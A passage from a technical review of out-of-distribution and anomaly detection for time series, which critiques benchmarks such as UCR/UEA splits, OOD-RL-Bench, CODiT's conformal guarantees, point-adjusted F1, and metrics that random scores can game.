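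Some of the weak detection may therefore come from weak classifiers. Across datasets, the AUROC of deep feature modelling correlated with the classifier's accuracy at 0.89, compared with 0.49 for MSP. The stronger correlation shows only that feature-based detectors work better where the classifier works better, though Gungor and colleagues take it as a sign that these detectors suit time series better. Comparing the detectors' AUROC directly gives better evidence for that claim.

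### Using every other dataset

Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni (2026), in *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection*, returned to using other datasets as OOD data, on a much larger scale. They used each of the 158 UCR and UEA datasets in turn as ID and the rest as OOD. They grouped the datasets by type of signal, such as human activity, audio or heart recordings. OOD datasets of the same type as the ID data are near-OOD, and the others are far-OOD.

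Their detector, HyperTF, uses two networks. One reads the series and the other reads its frequency spectrum, which shows how much of the signal consists of slow or fast oscillations. Each network turns its input into a feature vector $z$ of length 1, which is a point on a sphere. Every class $c$ has a direction $\mu_c$ on the same sphere, and training moves the vectors of a class towards its direction by maximising

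$$p(y=c \mid z) = \frac{\exp(\mu_c^\top z / \tau)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(\mu_{c'}^\top z / \tau)},$$

where a smaller $\tau$ produces tighter clusters. An additional term keeps the two networks' vectors for the same input close together. To score a new input, HyperTF joins the two vectors and computes a version of the Mahalanobis distance.

The table gives some of the results as AUROC multiplied by 100, so 50 is chance level. MSP and the plain Mahalanobis distance use ordinary classifiers. SSD+ combines contrastive training with the same distance that HyperTF uses, and is one of the strongest competitors.

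| Archive and method | Near-OOD | Far: activity | Far: audio | Far: motion | Far: heart | Far: spectra | Far: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCR, MSP | 54.45 | 55.69 | 43.38 | 42.22 | 70.01 | 38.82 | 49.87 |
| UCR, Mahalanobis | 91.90 | 97.03 | 74.73 | 84.85 | 97.03 | 99.56 | 95.81 |
| UCR, SSD+ | 93.83 | 97.85 | 92.99 | 92.01 | 99.76 | 99.64 | 97.08 |
| UCR, HyperTF | 93.94 | 99.13 | 94.63 | 93.91 | 99.48 | 99.95 | 99.40 |
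| UEA, MSP | 55.19 | 49.22 | 14.82 | 72.58 | 32.18 | 38.96 | 61.02 |
| UEA, Mahalanobis | 87.56 | 88.53 | 99.87 | 98.35 | 91.20 | 92.32 | 82.77 |
| UEA, SSD+ | 93.44 | 93.91 | 99.39 | 99.87 | 96.85 | 92.20 | 91.16 |
| UEA, HyperTF | 97.76 | 96.61 | 98.65 | 99.94 | 95.24 | 99.77 | 99.55 |

MSP is close to useless here, and in several columns it is well below chance, meaning the classifiers were usually more confident about unfamiliar signals than about familiar ones. Using the Mahalanobis distance instead on the same classifiers raises the UCR near-OOD result from 54 to 92, and all of HyperTF's special training adds only two more points. The choice of score matters just as much on HyperTF's own networks. When trained with extra outlier data, they reach 98.23 on UEA near-OOD with the improved Mahalanobis distance but 46.85 with MSP. Feature distances therefore beat confidence in both benchmarks,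 although the benchmarks differ in almost every other respect.

The frequency spectrum contributes less to HyperTF than its name suggests. Lunardi and colleagues added the method's parts one at a time on the UEA data. The largest gain in near-OOD AUROC with the Mahalanobis distance, from 94.74 to 97.63, came from a simple linear mapping of the channels at each time step. The AUROC was 97.47 after they added the frequency network and the term that aligns it with the other network.

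### How resizing can reveal the source

A network accepts only one input shape, so Lunardi and colleagues fit each OOD series to the shape of the ID data. They stretch or compress it to the right length by linear interpolation, which fills in values along straight lines between neighbouring measurements. If the series has too many channels, they keep only the first ones. If it has too few, they copy its channels until there are enough.

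This avoids blocks of zeros but can leave other traces. PenDigits, which records pen movements, has eight time steps, while EigenWorms, which records worm movements, has 17,984. Both have the type "motion", so they count as near-OOD for each other. When EigenWorms is the ID dataset, each PenDigits series becomes seven straight lines of about 2,570 steps each. Copying channels can be just as conspicuous. JapaneseVowels and DuckDuckGeese are both audio datasets, but JapaneseVowels has 12 channels and DuckDuckGeese has 1,345. To match DuckDuckGeese, each channel of a vowel recording has to appear at least 112 times. A detector could recognise the straight lines or repeated channels without learning anything about the ID data.

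During training, HyperTF cuts each ID series to between 75% and 99% of its length and stretches it back. This may make the network less sensitive to mild interpolation, but it does not prepare it for a series stretched two-thousandfold. The paper reports no experiment that separates the effect of resizing from that of the signal. A simple one would be to compress the ID test series to the length of the OOD series, stretch them back, and measure how much the AUROC falls.

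Some dataset pairs have the opposite problem, because the OOD data appear to be the ID data under another name. Worms and WormsTwoClass have the same numbers of series of the same length, but Worms has five labels and WormsTwoClass has two. FaceAll and FacesUCR each have 2,250 series, divided differently into training and test sets. The clearest case is InsectEPGRegularTrain and InsectEPGSmallTrain. Their test sets are the same size and, judging by their names, they differ only in the amount of training data. They are the only two datasets of their type, so each is the other's entire near-OOD test, and even a perfect detector would get an AUROC of about 0.5 on it.

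UCR seems to contain at least six such pairs. Under the paper's averaging, they lower the best possible near-OOD score by only about one point, but that is more than HyperTF's lead of 0.11 points over SSD+.

Some of the types are also questionable. When a type has only one dataset, Lunardi and colleagues take near-OOD data from the most similar type. For the only UCR audio dataset, a set of speech sounds, they use the "spectro" type because spectrograms are transformations of audio. But the UCR datasets of that type include Beef, Coffee and OliveOil, which are light spectra of food. In UEA, the "other" type consists of a dataset of astronomical brightness measurements and one of San Francisco road traffic, and each serves as near-OOD data for the other.

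### Which choice is better?

Lunardi and colleagues also object that splitting one dataset by class assumes that ID and OOD data come from identical sensors. A deployed system also encounters new sensors, recording procedures and groups of people, which a class split doesn't include. They add that in datasets with few classes, the test is hard to distinguish from open-set recognition.

Each side is right about the weakness of the other's test, but the cross-dataset benchmark doesn't supply what Lunardi and colleagues say is missing. Suppose a hospital replaces its heart monitors, so the recordings change but the patients have the same conditions as before. In the cross-dataset benchmark, as in image tests that borrow from other datasets, a new source almost always brings new classes too, so a high score is weak evidence that a detector would respond to a new monitor. To isolate a change of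 sensor, a benchmark would need the same classes recorded by different devices.

The published scores fit the claim that data from other datasets is easier to detect, but they don't show how much easier, because the two papers use different networks and average over different datasets and detectors. Neither paper runs the same detectors under both protocols. Doing so on the 13 datasets they share would settle much of the argument.

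The word "near" adds to the confusion. Lunardi and colleagues call a dataset near-OOD if it has the same type of signal as the ID data. Gungor and colleagues don't use the term, but their hidden classes come from the same dataset as the ID data and would count as near-OOD by the usual standards of image research. These classes are closer to the ID data than almost anything in the HyperTF benchmark, so a near-OOD AUROC of 0.94 on HyperTF doesn't imply that a fitness watch will detect an unfamiliar exercise.

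### Medical and industrial signals

Class splits on larger medical datasets help show whether the low scores in TS-OOD are due only to small datasets. In *Enhancing ECG Classification Robustness with Lightweight Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Filters*, Ibrahim, Meijer and colleagues (2025) used PTB-XL, which has 21,799 ten-second heart recordings from 18,869 patients. They held out one of four groups of heart conditions at a time and trained six kinds of detector that need no class labels and are small enough for a wearable device.

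| Unfamiliar data | Best AUROC |
|---|---|
| Hypertrophy (thickened heart muscle) | 0.81 |
| Conduction disturbances | 0.77 |
| Heart attack | 0.69 |
| ST/T changes (an altered phase of the heartbeat) | 0.68 |
| Recordings too noisy to read, from another database | 0.99 |

New conditions were hard to detect even with thousands of training recordings, so small datasets probably don't fully explain the results in TS-OOD. The limits on the detectors' size and the lack of labels may have lowered the scores somewhat. Some patients also had both a hidden condition and a known one, which made their recordings partly familiar. Detection of noise was nearly perfect, so a test's difficulty depends heavily on the kind of unfamiliar data. A developer who tested a heart monitor only on bad recordings would overestimate how well it detects new conditions.

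Results on brain signals were similar. *Temporal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Asynchronous Motor Imagery Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that let people control a device by imagining movements. The classifier was trained to recognize imagined movements of the left and right hand, and the OOD data were imagined movements of the feet or tongue. MSP had an average AUROC of 0.50 on a dataset with nine people and 0.56 on one with four. DICE scored 0.24 on the smaller dataset, which means it usually ranked the foot or tongue movements as more familiar than the hand movements.

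Liu and colleagues' own detector adds information that a still image can't provide. It compares the features $f_t$ of the current two-second window with those of the two windows before it:

$$S_{\text{temp}} = \lVert f_t - 2f_{t-1} + f_{t-2} \rVert.$$

The value is high when the features change abruptly, as Liu and colleagues expect them to during unfamiliar brain activity. This score alone reached 0.68 on the larger dataset and 0.79 on the smaller one. A combination of Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances did slightly better, with 0.69 and 0.81, and the full detector, which also includes the energy score, reached 0.70 and 0.86. These are averages, and results for individual people in the larger dataset ranged from 0.51 to 0.92. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that imagined foot movements are a controlled substitute for what a real system would encounter, such as wandering attention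 or a reaction to a sudden noise.

Research on industrial faults sometimes combines new classes with new conditions. *Physics-Informed Graph Learning with Uncertainty Awareness for Open-Set Domain Generalization* (2026) uses vibration recordings of bearings in one normal and nine faulty states. The task is to reject unknown faults while the operating conditions change. Its detector flags a recording if the features are more than three standard deviations from the closest known class, or if the distance to that class is more than 0.3 times the distance to the next one. A known fault still counts as known when the machine runs under a different load, so a detector that only responds to changed conditions will raise false alarms. Cross-dataset tests don't count these as errors, because they treat every change of conditions as OOD.

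### Pretrained models

Gungor and colleagues gave the lack of large pretrained networks as one reason time series are harder than images. Several now exist, but there is limited evidence that they help with unfamiliar data. In *Modular Bayesian Foundation Models*, Toure, Pham and colleagues (2026) keep a collection of networks pretrained on different kinds of signals. When a new dataset arrives, they divide each network's uncertainty on that dataset by its uncertainty on its own training data, and use the networks with the lowest ratios. This is closely related to OOD detection, but the ratio describes a whole dataset rather than a single input, and in their main comparisons they judge the choice of networks by the quality of the resulting forecasts.

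*A Comprehensive Benchmark of Source-Free Universal Domain Adaptation on Time Series Representations* (Mussard, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a direct test. A classifier must handle a new source of recordings that lacks some known classes and contains some unknown ones. It can adapt to unlabelled data from the new source before classifying recordings from the known classes and rejecting the rest. The H-score, the harmonic mean of the accuracies on known and unknown classes, is high only if both are high. Mussard and colleagues compared three pretrained models, MOMENT, Mantis and Chronos, with four ordinary networks on two datasets of human activities and one of sleep recordings.

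The pretrained models had no consistent advantage. Mantis performed best with two of the four adaptation methods on one activity dataset. On the other two datasets, an ordinary network performed best with every method.

The benchmark also showed that results can depend heavily on the rejection threshold, a problem that AUROC can't show. Most of the adaptation methods apply MSP by rejecting an input when the classifier's highest probability falls below a fixed threshold. A wide range of thresholds works about equally well on images, but only a narrow range works on the activity data, where the H-score with Mantis and Chronos is close to zero at most settings. The best threshold also changes from one pair of sources to another within the same dataset. When Mussard and colleagues set the threshold automatically from the unlabelled data, the H-score of Mantis with one method rose from 8.5% to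 59.6%.

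## Faults in order, timing and dynamics

The tests built on the UCR and UEA archives replace an entire series with one from another class or dataset. Many real faults are subtler, because a sequence can be abnormal even when every reading in it is normal. Suppose two sensors measure the heights of the left and right ends of a seesaw on a scale from 0 to 3. One end rises as the other falls, so the heights always add up to 3, and a full swing takes six readings.

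| Condition | Left end | Right end |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 1 2 3 2 1 | 3 2 1 0 1 2 |
| Delay: the left sensor runs two readings late | 2 1 0 1 2 3 | 3 2 1 0 1 2 |
| Reordering: the readings arrive in the wrong order | 2 0 3 1 1 2 | 1 3 0 2 2 1 |
| Broken correlation: the right channel copies the left | 0 1 2 3 2 1 | 0 1 2 3 2 1 |
| Slow drift: a stiffening hinge has gradually halved the speed | 0 0 1 1 2 2 | 3 3 2 2 1 1 |

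A detector that scores each number by itself can't flag any of these faults. Checking that the heights add up to 3 exposes the delay and the broken correlation, but a detector must compare successive readings to find the reordering or the drift. If both sensors ran two readings late, the heights would be 2 1 0 1 2 3 and 1 2 3 2 1 0, which is a normal swing. A detector can notice that delay only with information from outside the sensors, such as a record of when someone pushed.

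*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test in which only the relation between successive readings changes. The simplest version is a stream of random noise whose values are independent at first. At a random moment, each value starts to depend on an earlier one, while the noise stays equally strong. A smudge on a camera lens has a similar effect because it causes the same error in frame after frame.

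One of the detectors they tested, PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model), predicts the next reading from the current one and the action taken, and uses the prediction error as its score. Its AUROC was 0.51 when each value depended on the previous one and 0.50 when it depended on the one before that. This makes sense, because a model trained on independent noise learns that the next value can fall anywhere in the usual range. DEXTER, their own detector, computes many statistics over ten readings at a time, including correlations between successive values, and reached 0.89 and 0.83. PEDM was much better at detecting a large, sudden disturbance. When severe noise affected the actions of an agent balancing a pole on a cart, PEDM's AUROC was 0.98 and DEXTER's was 0.55.

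### Nine faults on a simulated lander

*OOD-RL-Bench*, released in July 2026, covers a wider range of faults. It uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The agent lands a simulated spacecraft. At each timestep, it receives eight numbers for the craft's position, velocity, tilt and rotation, and whether each leg touches the ground. It then fires one of three engines or does nothing.

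A run lasts up to 500 timesteps, and the fault begins at timestep 166. The developers fitted eight detectors to 30 clean runs and tested them on 20 faulty runs for each of nine faults. All the results come from this one environment and one trained agent, so small differences between detectors mean little.

Five of the faults are edits to finished recordings. The other four happen while the agent is flying, because they change the agent's later inputs. Suppose the left engine fires whenever the agent calls for the main one. The craft tilts, the agent tries to correct the tilt, and each correction changes the craft's path. If someone only changed "main" to "left" in an old recording, the craft would still move as if the main engine had fired, and a detector might flag a contradiction that no real craft would produce.

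In the benchmark's edited recordings, the agent flew with correct readings and the developers added the sensor delay afterwards. The test therefore represents a fault in the data sent to a monitor, not in the data the agent uses. An agent that flew by a delayed sensor would act on old readings and probably overcorrect, which these recordings can't show.

The table gives the best detector for each fault. "Window statistics" are summaries of the last few readings, such as their average and spread, and "density" measures how common a state was in the clean runs.

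| Fault | What changes | Injected into | Best detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Random errors in all eight numbers | Recording | Window statistics | 0.999 |
| Dropout | Some numbers randomly become zero | Recording | Window statistics | 0.998 |
| Broken correlation | Some channels are shuffled across time | Recording | Window statistics | 0.999 |
| Regime switch | All readings shift and vary more | Recording | Density | 0.997 |
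| Observation delay | Readings are up to ten timesteps old | Recording | PEDM | 0.697 |
| Stuck actuator | An engine command often repeats | Live run | Density | 0.919 |
| Scaled dynamics | Every movement is larger by a fixed factor | Live run | PEDM | 0.927 |
| Action-conditioned dynamics | Movements are larger only after the main engine fires | Live run | PEDM | 0.636 |
| Gradual drift | Movements grow larger over 200 timesteps | Live run | PEDM | 0.869 |

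Observation delay is hard to detect for the same reason as a delay in both seesaw sensors. All eight numbers are late together, so the recorded movement is real and normal. The only clue is a possible mismatch with the engine command recorded beside it, which is the kind of mismatch PEDM can detect. If the agent gave the same command at both moments, there is no mismatch. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the faulty timesteps, PEDM also flagged 84.6% of the clean ones.

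The AUROC of 0.636 for action-conditioned dynamics may reflect the labels as much as the detectors. The benchmark labels every timestep from 166 onwards as faulty, but the physics changes only when the main engine fires. Suppose it fires at a quarter of those timesteps. A detector that detected every altered movement, and nothing else, would rank that quarter above all the clean timesteps and do no better than chance on the rest. Its AUROC would be 0.25 + 0.75/2, or about 0.63. To do better, it would also have to detect that the craft was in unusual positions.

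The 0.999 for broken correlation is also easy to misread. Shuffling a channel across time makes the craft's recorded position or speed jump between timesteps, and a detector can flag these jumps without checking how the channels relate. Replacing one channel with the same channel from another clean run would test correlation better, because each channel would still look normal by itself.

Results also depend on how severe the developers made each fault. On scaled dynamics, PEDM's AUROC is 0.927 when movements are 2.2 times their normal size, but 0.608 when they are 1.15 times.

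### Comparing scores from the same timesteps

A detector's score can change during a run even when nothing goes wrong, because the craft starts high above the ground and ends up on it. If a benchmark compares scores from before and after a fault in the same run, a useless detector that outputs the timestep number gets a perfect AUROC of 1.

*OOD-RL-Bench* avoids this with a matched-time comparison. For each faulty run, it uses a clean run with the same random seed and computes AUROC from two groups of scores:

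$$\{S_t^{\text{faulty}} : t \geq t^*\} \quad \text{and} \quad \{S_t^{\text{clean}} : t \geq t^*\},$$

where $t^*$ is the timestep at which the fault begins. The timestep counter gives both groups identical scores, so its AUROC falls to 0.5.

This control made a large difference to the Lyapunov detector, which measures how quickly similar stretches of movement diverge from each other. Averaged over the nine faults, its AUROC was 0.901 when the developers compared scores within each run and 0.539 when they matched times. They also ran it on fault-free flights, labelled everything from timestep 166 onwards as faulty, and got 0.812. Matching times lowered PEDM's AUROC much less, from 0.935 to 0.874.

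Nasvytis and colleagues compared scores within each run. That is harmless for their stream of pure noise, which doesn't change until the fault begins, but it could have inflated their results on moving systems such as the cart and pole.

A matched-time comparison still can't isolate a live fault completely. The faulty and clean runs soon diverge, leaving the craft in different positions at the same time step, so a high AUROC may come from detecting the fault's consequences rather than the fault itself. For example, the best detector of a stuck actuator doesn't use the engine commands and responds instead to the unusual states that follow. The method also needs a matching clean run for every faulty one, which is available from a simulator but not from a factory's records of a real breakdown.

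In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) extended the benchmark to six simulated environments, with ten separately trained agents in each. When they labelled part of each clean run as faulty, eight of the 15 detectors appeared to detect a fault. This control also changed their view of their own detector, ACTI, which compares how well learned models predict each movement forwards and backwards in time. Giving ACTI the agent's actions seemed to raise its AUROC by 0.09 in a pilot with one agent and comparisons within runs, but the gain was 0.01 with ten agents and matched times.

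ACTI had the highest average AUROC, 0.958, but that average covers only noise, dropout, regime switches and stuck actuators. Mittag and colleagues could not set the other faults to a suitable range of severities in every environment. They had to exclude observation delay from four of the six environments because a longer delay sometimes changed the readings less than a shorter one. Repetitive movement may explain this. If a seesaw repeats its motion every six readings, a six-reading delay leaves its sensor readings unchanged.

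They could test delay on the lander, where PEDM did best with an AUROC of 0.733. Nearly all the detectors that ignore the agent's actions scored between 0.49 and 0.52. Averaged over five severities, the best results on the lander were 0.805 for scaled dynamics and 0.729 for gradual drift, both well below the figures from the first study.

### How CODiT detects unfamiliar sequences

Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *CODiT*, took a different approach and trained a network on the order of normal data. For driving video, the method works as follows:

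1. Take a window of 16 successive frames from normal driving and apply a randomly chosen transformation: double the speed, shuffle the frames, reverse them, reverse only the second half, or leave them unchanged.
2. Train a network to predict which transformation this was.
3. For a new window, apply a random transformation and compute the network's prediction error, $\alpha = -\log q$, where $q$ is the probability it gives to the correct answer. Kaur and colleagues expect larger errors on unfamiliar kinds of movement.
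4. Convert the error into a conformal p-value by comparing it with the errors $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_n$ on $n$ normal windows that the network did not train on, called the calibration set:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{j : \alpha_j \geq \alpha\}}{n+1}.$$

5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 to get $K$ p-values, combine them, and flag the window if the result is below a threshold $\epsilon$.

A conformal p-value is therefore the share of windows, counting the new one, whose error is at least as large as the new window's. If one of 13 calibration windows has a larger error, the p-value is 2/14, or about 0.14. When the new and calibration windows are independent and come from the same distribution, the probability of a p-value at or below $\epsilon$ is at most $\epsilon$. This holds even if the network is poor, although a poor network won't detect much.

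Step 5 uses Fisher's method, which multiplies the p-values to get $t = p_1 p_2 \cdots p_K$ and then computes

$$P = t \sum_{i=0}^{K-1} \frac{(-\log t)^i}{i!}.$$

For independent p-values from normal data, $P$ is also a valid p-value. Two p-values of 0.1 give $t = 0.01$ and $P = 0.01 \times (1 + 4.61)$, or about 0.056, which is stronger evidence than either alone. Kaur and colleagues combined 20 p-values in their main driving tests and 100 for walking patterns.

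### Dependence between windows

Overlapping windows from the same drive share most of their frames, so they are not independent. Kaur and colleagues therefore take only one random window from each calibration drive. This leaves 13 or 14 calibration windows, so a single p-value can't fall below 1/15, or about 0.067. Triggering an alarm at a 5% threshold therefore requires combining several p-values.

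Fisher's method also needs the p-values to be independent, and the proof has a gap here. Kaur and colleagues treat them as independent because each has its own random transformation and sample of calibration windows, but all of them are computed from the same new window. If a normal window is difficult for the network, many of its p-values will probably be low. In the extreme case of 20 identical p-values, Fisher's method at a 5% threshold raises an alarm whenever the shared value is below about 0.25, so about a quarter of normal windows would cause false alarms.

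The measured false-alarm rates were much better than that. With five p-values and 14 calibration windows, they stayed below the chosen threshold. With about 862 calibration windows, some of them overlapping, they averaged close to the threshold. This is somewhat reassuring, but dependence could do more harm when the detector combines 20 or 100 p-values.

The guarantee also applies to only one window at a time. A stream of windows would need a fresh calibration set for each, which Kaur and colleagues consider too slow, so they reuse fixed sets. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) proved in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that reuse can raise the false-alarm rate when Fisher's method is applied across many inputs to test whether a whole batch is normal, because an unlucky calibration set affects every p-value in the batch. With large samples and three times as many test inputs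 as calibration inputs, a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% becomes 20.5%.

A higher threshold for Fisher's statistic corrects for the shared calibration set, and *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (2023) gives the formula. The higher threshold doesn't correct for overlap between the test windows.

A later version of CODiT, in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Dependent Data for Cyber-physical Systems with Conformal Guarantees* (2024), merges the results of overlapping windows to judge a whole recording. One of its merging rules is the Bonferroni method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of windows. This rule allows any dependence between windows but requires each window's own p-value to be valid, so it doesn't fix the gap in the original proof.

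### Results on driving and walking

On simulated driving, CODiT had an AUROC of 0.997 for fog, 0.989 for night and 0.967 for snow. Each of these conditions is visible in a single frame, and a detector that scores frames separately did slightly better on snow, with 0.975.

Two other driving tests depend on the relation between frames. In both, CODiT beat an earlier detector based on optical flow, the apparent motion between frames. In the first, the camera gets stuck and repeats one image. CODiT's design almost guarantees success here, because shuffling or reversing 16 identical frames changes nothing, so no network could tell which transformation was applied. A program that checked whether successive frames were identical would also catch this fault.

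The second test used real video of skidding cars. With five p-values, Kaur and colleagues got an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.88 using three transformations, and 0.91 using all five. But the normal videos showed cars driving straight, so the test doesn't show whether CODiT would classify a car following an ordinary bend in the road as normal.

For walking patterns, the normal data came from healthy people and the OOD data from patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), Parkinson's disease or Huntington's disease. The network predicted which frequency filter Kaur and colleagues had applied to each part of the data, instead of predicting changes of order. The filters removed either slow or fast variation. The baseline was a one-class support vector machine, which learned a boundary around normal data from correlations between readings at different times.

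| Patients | CODiT, 16 readings | Baseline, 16 readings | CODiT, 20 readings | Baseline, 20 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALS | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Parkinson's | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Huntington's | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.77 |

CODiT did better in every comparison except ALS with the shorter window. But the healthy group had only 16 people, with six used for training, five for calibration and five for testing. The many healthy test windows come from the same five people, so they are not independent, and one person with an unusual walk could noticeably change every AUROC in the table.

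## Scoring alarms in a continuous stream

A detector in a car or a heart monitor has to decide continuously whether to raise an alarm. Most OOD tests score separate inputs or pool the scores of many timesteps, so they don't measure how quickly an alarm comes or how often false alarms occur. Researchers in time-series anomaly detection, a much larger field, have argued for years about how to score alarms.

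Anomaly detection benchmarks can't simply replace OOD benchmarks, because the task is different. *PaAno* (Park and Kang, 2026) describes anomaly detection as finding points or segments within a sequence that deviate from normal behaviour. It usually compares them with the rest of the same series, whereas OOD detection compares an input with a model's training data. Suppose a hospital has a classifier trained on adult heartbeats. A newborn's heart beats much faster, so the whole recording is OOD, but if the rhythm is steady, no part of it is unusual for that newborn. An adult's recording with a single early heartbeat contains an anomaly, but it may not be OOD, because the classifier may have learned early heartbeats as one of its classes.

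This difference affects which data a benchmark accepts. Liu and Paparrizos introduced TSB-AD in *The Elephant in the Room* (2024) as a benchmark meant to contain only anomalies that a detector can find from the series itself. They consider it a flaw to relabel the rarest class of a classification dataset as anomalous. Gungor and colleagues, however, build their OOD test by hiding some classes of a classification dataset.

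### Flawed datasets and their replacements

In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) found four flaws in popular datasets from Yahoo, NASA, the software company Numenta and others.

Many problems were trivial, meaning one line of basic MATLAB code could solve them. Such lines solved 316 of Yahoo's 367 series, mostly by flagging unusually large jumps between neighbouring values. Wu and Keogh tuned the settings separately for each series, so their one-liners aren't working detectors, but they show how obvious most of the anomalies are. Other datasets had an unrealistic density of anomalies, including three from NASA in which one continuous anomaly fills more than half of the test data.

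Wrong labels were a third flaw. Numenta's record of taxi demand in New York has five labelled anomalies, including Thanksgiving and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh found at least seven more events that deserved a label, such as Independence Day and a large protest, so a detector that found only those would score zero. Finally, Yahoo's anomalies cluster near the end of the series, which Wu and Keogh call run-to-failure bias, perhaps because recordings often stop when a system breaks. A program that always flags the last point therefore has a good chance of being right.

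In response, Wu and Keogh built the UCR Anomaly Archive, which is separate from the UCR classification archive. It has 250 single-channel series, each with exactly one anomaly. A detector marks the most likely location of the anomaly in each series, and its score is the share of series it gets right. Some anomalies are natural, and a second recording confirms them. For example, an electrocardiogram recorded at the same time as one blood-flow signal shows an abnormal heartbeat. Other anomalies are artificial but plausible. For one series, Wu and Keogh took the right-foot steps of a person with a limp and replaced one of them with a left-foot step. Nine out of ten volunteers could find it by eye.

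Using one anomaly per series makes the score easy to understand, but it doesn't test whether the detector can tell if a series contains an anomaly. Wu and Keogh accept this limitation and suggest measuring false alarms separately. Liu and Paparrizos also object that real recordings often contain several anomalies, and that some of the archive's series have other suspicious stretches that aren't labeled.

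TSB-AD is larger, with 870 single-channel and 200 multichannel series from 40 datasets. Four people inspected the data, and a separate tuning set keeps researchers from adjusting detectors on the test series. TSB-AD keeps 228 of the 250 series in the UCR Anomaly Archive, 28 of Numenta's 58 and 259 of Yahoo's 367, according to *Patch-based Memory Gate Model in Time Series Foundation Model* (2025). Wu and Keogh had recommended abandoning the Yahoo data. Liu and Paparrizos argue that easy anomalies can still be informative, because sophisticated detectors sometimes miss them. *Bridging Classification and Reconstruction* (2026) nevertheless excludes TSB-AD's Yahoo and Numenta series, among others, as still flawed.

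The way Liu and Paparrizos chose some series may also favour existing detectors. To get single-channel series from multichannel recordings, they ran several detectors on every channel and kept the channels where the best detector did well. This removes channels unrelated to the fault, but it can also remove anomalies that no current detector finds.

Researchers also use TSB-AD offline. *Disjoint or Overlapping?* (2026), for example, rescales each series using the average and spread of the entire recording, including readings after the anomaly. A live monitor doesn't have those later readings, so a good TSB-AD score is weak evidence that a detector will work live.

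*No Scale Left Behind* (2026) still used TSB-AD as a main benchmark in September 2026. *TAB* (2025) is a newer and larger collection, with 1,635 single-channel series and 29 multichannel datasets. The most recent, SHAD, dates from October 2026. In *Detect, Explain, Interpret*, Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues (2026) recorded 171 measurements a minute from a cloud-storage system while they disconnected disks, cut servers off from the network and stopped storage programs.

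SHAD comes closer to OOD detection than the others because 83 of its 215 recordings contain no failure, and some detectors train only on those. These detectors were better at finding faint failures, such as the loss of one disk, while a clustering method without this training did better on failures that affected the whole system. Every recording has the same workload, so the benchmark can't test whether a detector would mistake a heavier workload for a failure.

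### Point adjustment

A benchmark with good data can still mislead if its scoring rule rewards guesswork. Anomaly researchers often use F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where recall is the share of anomalous points that the detector flags. For years, they usually applied point adjustment first. This rule, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, counts every point of an anomaly as flagged if the detector flags any of them. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) explains the justification, which is that a single alert is enough for a human operator to find the whole anomaly.

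Suppose a series has 1,000 points and one anomaly of 100 points. A program that flags 5% of points at random will typically flag five anomalous points and 45 normal ones. Its precision is 5/50 and its recall 5/100, which gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.10 \times 0.05}{0.10 + 0.05} \approx 0.07.$$

With point adjustment, all 100 anomalous points count as flagged. Precision rises to 100/145, or 0.69, recall rises to 1, and F1 becomes 0.82. The program needs to flag only one of the 100 points by luck, and its chance of flagging at least one is over 99%.

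Compare a detector that has found the anomaly but is a little early, flagging the 50 points before it and the first 50 points of it:

| | Anomalous points flagged | Normal points flagged | F1 | F1 with point adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flags | 5 | 45 | 0.07 | 0.82 |
| Early detector | 50 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Point adjustment puts the random flags ahead. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) reports a similar jump, with adjustment raising the F1 of one set of predictions from 0.32 to 0.85. Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that random scores could match the best published detectors under this rule. A random score did less well when Liu and Paparrizos ranked it alongside 32 real detectors by adjusted F1, but it still came 26th, ahead of some of the real detectors.

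Several stricter versions exist. Kim and colleagues proposed PA%K, which adjusts an anomaly only if the detector has flagged at least K% of it. With K at 20, the F1 of the random flags in the example stays at 0.07. Another version credits only a flag within the first $k$ points of the anomaly. With $k=10$, the random flags would earn credit only about 40% of the time. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024) also counts each anomaly as one event, however long it lasts. The random flags would then have one correct event and up to 45 false ones, for an F1 of about 0.04.

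### Random scores against the newer metrics

Researchers have proposed many other replacements, and *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* analyses 37 metrics. Affiliation-F1 measures how close in time the flags are to the anomaly. The VUS metrics ("volume under the surface") widen each anomaly by a tolerance margin and average the results over many margins, so a slightly early or late alarm lowers the score only slightly. VUS-ROC averages AUROC in this way, and VUS-PR averages AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. TSB-AD uses VUS-PR as its main metric.

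In July 2026, Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested whether random scores could exploit these metrics too. The main data were the 250 series of the UCR Anomaly Archive, where the median prevalence is 0.34%. The test worked as follows:

1. Run six real detectors on a series and record the best result for each metric.
2. Produce 41 scores that contain no information about the anomaly: ten of pure noise, ten random walks, ten with one random spike, ten with regular spikes, and one constant.
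3. Take the best of $N$ such attempts, and count the series as exploited if it reaches at least 90% of the best real result.
4. Call a metric gameable if this happens on at least 25% of the series.

$N$ is the number of runs behind a published result. If a researcher tries ten random seeds and reports the best one, $N=10$.

| Metric | Median score of one random attempt | Series exploited, N=1 | N=10 | N=41 | Gameable from |
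|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation-F1 | 0.68 | 11% | 60% | 98% | N=3 |
| Range-AUC-ROC | 0.62 | 5% | 27% | 64% | N=9 |
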